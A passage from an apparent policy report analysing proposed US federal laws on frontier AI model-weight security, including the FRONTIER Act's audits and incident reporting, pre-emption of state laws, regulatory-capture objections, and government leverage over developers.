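Anthropic warned that applying the same test to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, also calls for legislation. It objects to the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that gave the affected company no due process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing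 and Shutting AI Down*, says the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and wants options between those two extremes.

A security standard would not have settled this dispute, because the government was worried about people misusing a model through its normal service. None of the conditions Sobhan lists expressly covers the theft of model weights.

### What the bills would require

The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act is the mildest of the main proposals. Four House members introduced it in June 2025 (Office of Representative Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025), and Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version. Under the bill, the NSA's AI Security Center would write and distribute security guidance (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation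 to Protect American AI Innovation*). The guidance would cover staff vetting, network access, counterintelligence, and ways to reduce theft and sabotage, according to MeriTalk. Companies would not have to follow it, but it could fill some of the gaps that Mitch and colleagues found in existing standards.

The FRONTIER Act goes much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Like the state laws, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers publish and follow a plan that covers the security of their model weights. Like Illinois, it would require an independent audit every year. It adds several duties that no state has:

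- Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any copying or alteration of them, within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the plans and review them every year.
- The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their measures against catastrophic risks are adequate, with a report at least every six months.
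- A developer that blacked out part of its published plan would have to give the Under Secretary the full version.

The developer with the weak plan, whose engineer took a bribe and copied the weights for a criminal gang, could keep the theft from the state in California until someone was injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have three days to report the theft. If the federal minimum included background checks and the company had skipped them, it could also be fined up to $1 million for every day the violation continued. Better protection would cost the company $200 million, and fines at the maximum rate would reach that sum after 200 days.

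That result depends on how the Under Secretary reads the bill. Each plan must include "information relating to" how the developer secures its weights. A cautious official or a company's lawyer could take this to mean that the minimum covers only what a plan must describe, not how strong the protection must be. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the kind of attacker that developers must be able to stop.

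The bill would also require developers to report "loss of control" of a model, but it doesn't define the term. This requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face breach. But the report would go to the Commerce Department, and the victim might still hear nothing. The bill also wouldn't put any duty on a cloud provider that only hosts other companies' models.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills reports that it would make developers give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make the June order's voluntary review compulsory. As Mills describes it, the bill would not require developers to protect their model weights.

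| Bill | Main duty on developers | Would it make them secure their weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | None; the NSA would write guidance | No | Not law as a separate bill in February 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a plan, pass audits, report incidents | Yes, but how well depends on later rules | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Let the NSA test models before release | No such duty reported | Introduced on 18 September 2026 |

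The status of the Readiness Act comes from AGORA's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), and the status of the FRONTIER Act comes from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Several other proposals would give the government power to stop a model. A House bill from July would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Mark Warner's bill pairs a mild voluntary reporting scheme with a requirement that developers give the NSA access to frontier models, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The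 bill is part of a package that would also put the data centres behind those models under federal oversight.

Another bill, introduced by Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers report customers they suspect of working for a foreign adversary, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The law generally forbids providers from giving customers' records to the government. The bill would help police who rents the providers' machines without making those machines more secure.

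Congress has done more through the annual defence bill, though only for companies that sell to the military. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The department is supposed to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, whose outside checks it suspended in July. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls for the next defence bill, according to The Washington Sun, but these would again concern who gets the chips rather than how well anyone protects a model.

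### Proposals for going further

On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government-set safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal minimum. The letter cites the summer's incidents as proof that companies cannot write their own rules. The incidents show that companies missed obvious precautions, but not that officials would have written better rules. The coalition also does not specify a security level.

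*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) supplies some of that detail. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as the government already does for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, where they could catch lapses such as OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests. The six-month deadline looks optimistic because RAND's experts disagreed deeply about defences against states.

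Feldman and colleagues address the eight proposals in their 30 November article to the president. A president can move faster than Congress, but a successor can undo the work just as quickly, as happened to the Diffusion rule. Feldman and colleagues assume that security against foreign spies is the government's job, a view with earlier supporters. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that leading AI developers resemble private nuclear facilities more than drug companies, so disclosure rules cannot protect them from Chinese espionage and sabotage.

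If that is right, a mandate that only requires companies to defend themselves is incomplete, because a private company cannot intercept a foreign agency's messages or learn from a secret source that one of its engineers is a target. *After Mythos*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes that the NSA offer developers and data centres voluntary help with detecting threats, and that the government test stronger protections in a small pilot first. Such help would make a later mandate cheaper to meet, but it would do little to improve security at a company that declined it.

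In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the most far-reaching plan by an industry leader. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government able to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan is mainly about how fast AI advances, but the wait could give a company time to secure a new model before relying on it.

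### Are the leading companies writing rules for their rivals?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by keeping out newcomers.

The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds allow a rough test of this charge. All of them count the previous three years together:

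| Group | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on new models, report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a plan, register, pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor |

The heaviest duties fall on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company using the law to hold down smaller rivals would want the opposite. A start-up that has spent $300 million on AI only has to submit the reports.

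The objection has some force for the middle group. Suppose a developer earns $60 million and spends $1.2 billion on AI over three years, and the plan, the audit and the extra security cost it $10 million a year. That is half of its average yearly revenue but only 2.5% of its average yearly AI spending. Its investors would notice the expense but could afford it. A requirement near RAND's SL4 might cost many times more, which would make the objection serious.

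The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules, but if training becomes cheaper, a small developer could build a dangerous model and escape most of the duties.

Amodei's waiting period would be an odd way to protect the leading AI company, since it would most burden whichever company has the strongest model. It could help a leader whose nearest rival was about to overtake it, because the rival would have to wait too. The power to block training carries a larger risk of favouritism, because officials would decide case by case.

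Regulatory capture can also happen under a voluntary approach. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the approach in the June order, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's own programme for sharing Mythos with trusted partners. Small developers could not read the text, so they had no opportunity to comment on it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to publish draft regulations and take comments from anyone. If Sacks's worry is that large companies will shape the rules, it applies more to the administration's approach than to the bill.

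### The president and the race with China

Trump's position has changed. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His party is not united behind him. Gold (2026) reports in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* that Senator Todd Young of Indiana has warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

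Competition with China can be an argument for or against mandatory standards, because security rules may slow American developers, while theft may help Chinese ones. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* warns that China could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them to its own purposes.

The disagreement depends on how much a security standard would reduce the chance of theft and how long it would delay American developers. IAPS estimates that China is seven to eight months behind. As a rough calculation, suppose that a theft would wipe out a lead of seven and a half months and that the standard would delay American developers by one month. The standard would protect the lead, on average, only if it cut the chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points. If it cut the chance by 10 points, as in the report's earlier example, any delay of more than about three weeks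 would reduce the lead by more than the standard saved.

This makes the objection strong against rules that slow research itself, such as the strict isolation in the SL5 draft, but weak against staff vetting, access limits and monitoring, which developers can mostly introduce while research continues. Nobody has yet measured how the isolation would affect productivity. The calculation also covers only the lead and leaves out what a thief might do with the model, which is the larger part of the case for a mandate.

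### Security powers as leverage

A government that can punish companies on security grounds can also use that power to win disputes about other matters. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main example. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. After the talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

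In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

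That reasoning could apply to almost any developer that keeps its weights private, since each can change its model. It is also hard to reconcile with security standards meant to keep the weights under the developer's control. A company could therefore follow RAND's recommendations and still be called a risk.

The dispute is a good reason to distrust broad discretion, but officials already have it. The government acted against Anthropic twice in four months, under laws that contain no security standard for AI. A narrow statute might give officials less discretion. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.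 Lutnick would have struggled to meet that test if Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is accurate.

Such a law would protect companies only if it replaced the older powers or if courts treated it as the proper route. Otherwise officials could still choose whichever law required the least proof. The choice of agency matters too. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a shift of control over AI policy towards intelligence agencies, which many people find dangerous. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers than the Commerce Department does, but a developer contesting a classified finding might not be able to see the evidence.

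### Who would do the checking?

Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models on its own. He is probably too pessimistic about testing the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong, so the government has people who can examine a model. He is right, though, about checking a company's buildings, staff and networks, which takes different skills. The agencies that already do such work have a mixed record, as FedRAMP's review of GCC High showed.

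There are few frontier developers, which keeps down the cost of examining them. Placing ten government examiners in each of ten companies, at $300,000 per examiner, would cost $30 million a year, far less than the $400 million that the single developer in the earlier example would spend on protection. The harder problem is hiring 100 people who understand both AI and espionage, since the companies they inspect can pay them far more.

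The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the work to private auditors and assessors. A federal office would still have to license the assessors, read their reports and notice when an assessor was too lenient. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of the register, so Congress would have to fund the rest every year.

Gupta suggests a public-private body that developers fund and a regulator backs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed a similar model with the industry, according to King & Spalding. It would follow FINRA, through which American brokers pay for their own supervision under a federal agency. This could solve the problem of salaries, but it would repeat the weakness of NERC in the power industry, where companies help write the standards they must meet.

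Congress has moved faster on a smaller step. On 25 June, a week after its introduction, the House science committee approved a bill that would establish a federal centre for evaluating AI, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have told the Government Accountability Office to audit how well developers protect their weights. That audit would cost little and would give Congress evidence before it chose a standard.

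### Replacing state laws before federal rules exist

Many of the federal proposals would also override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Companies want a single set of rules. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

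Their later FRONTIER Act would block state laws that give developers new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states would keep their powers over consumer protection and children's safety. BillTrack50's summary does not list cybersecurity among the blocked subjects, so a court might have to decide whether California could still require developers to protect their model weights.

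Replacing the state laws with the federal bill would in principle improve security, because the bill has stronger reporting duties and could establish a real minimum standard. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for a federal framework, points out that the necessary testing methods and certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to build. If Congress cancels the state laws first, developers could spend those years without either state or federal requirements.

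Under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, the first assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the law passed, even if officials met every deadline. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one got a licence. Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal duties by keeping each state duty in force until developers have to meet the federal one that replaces it.
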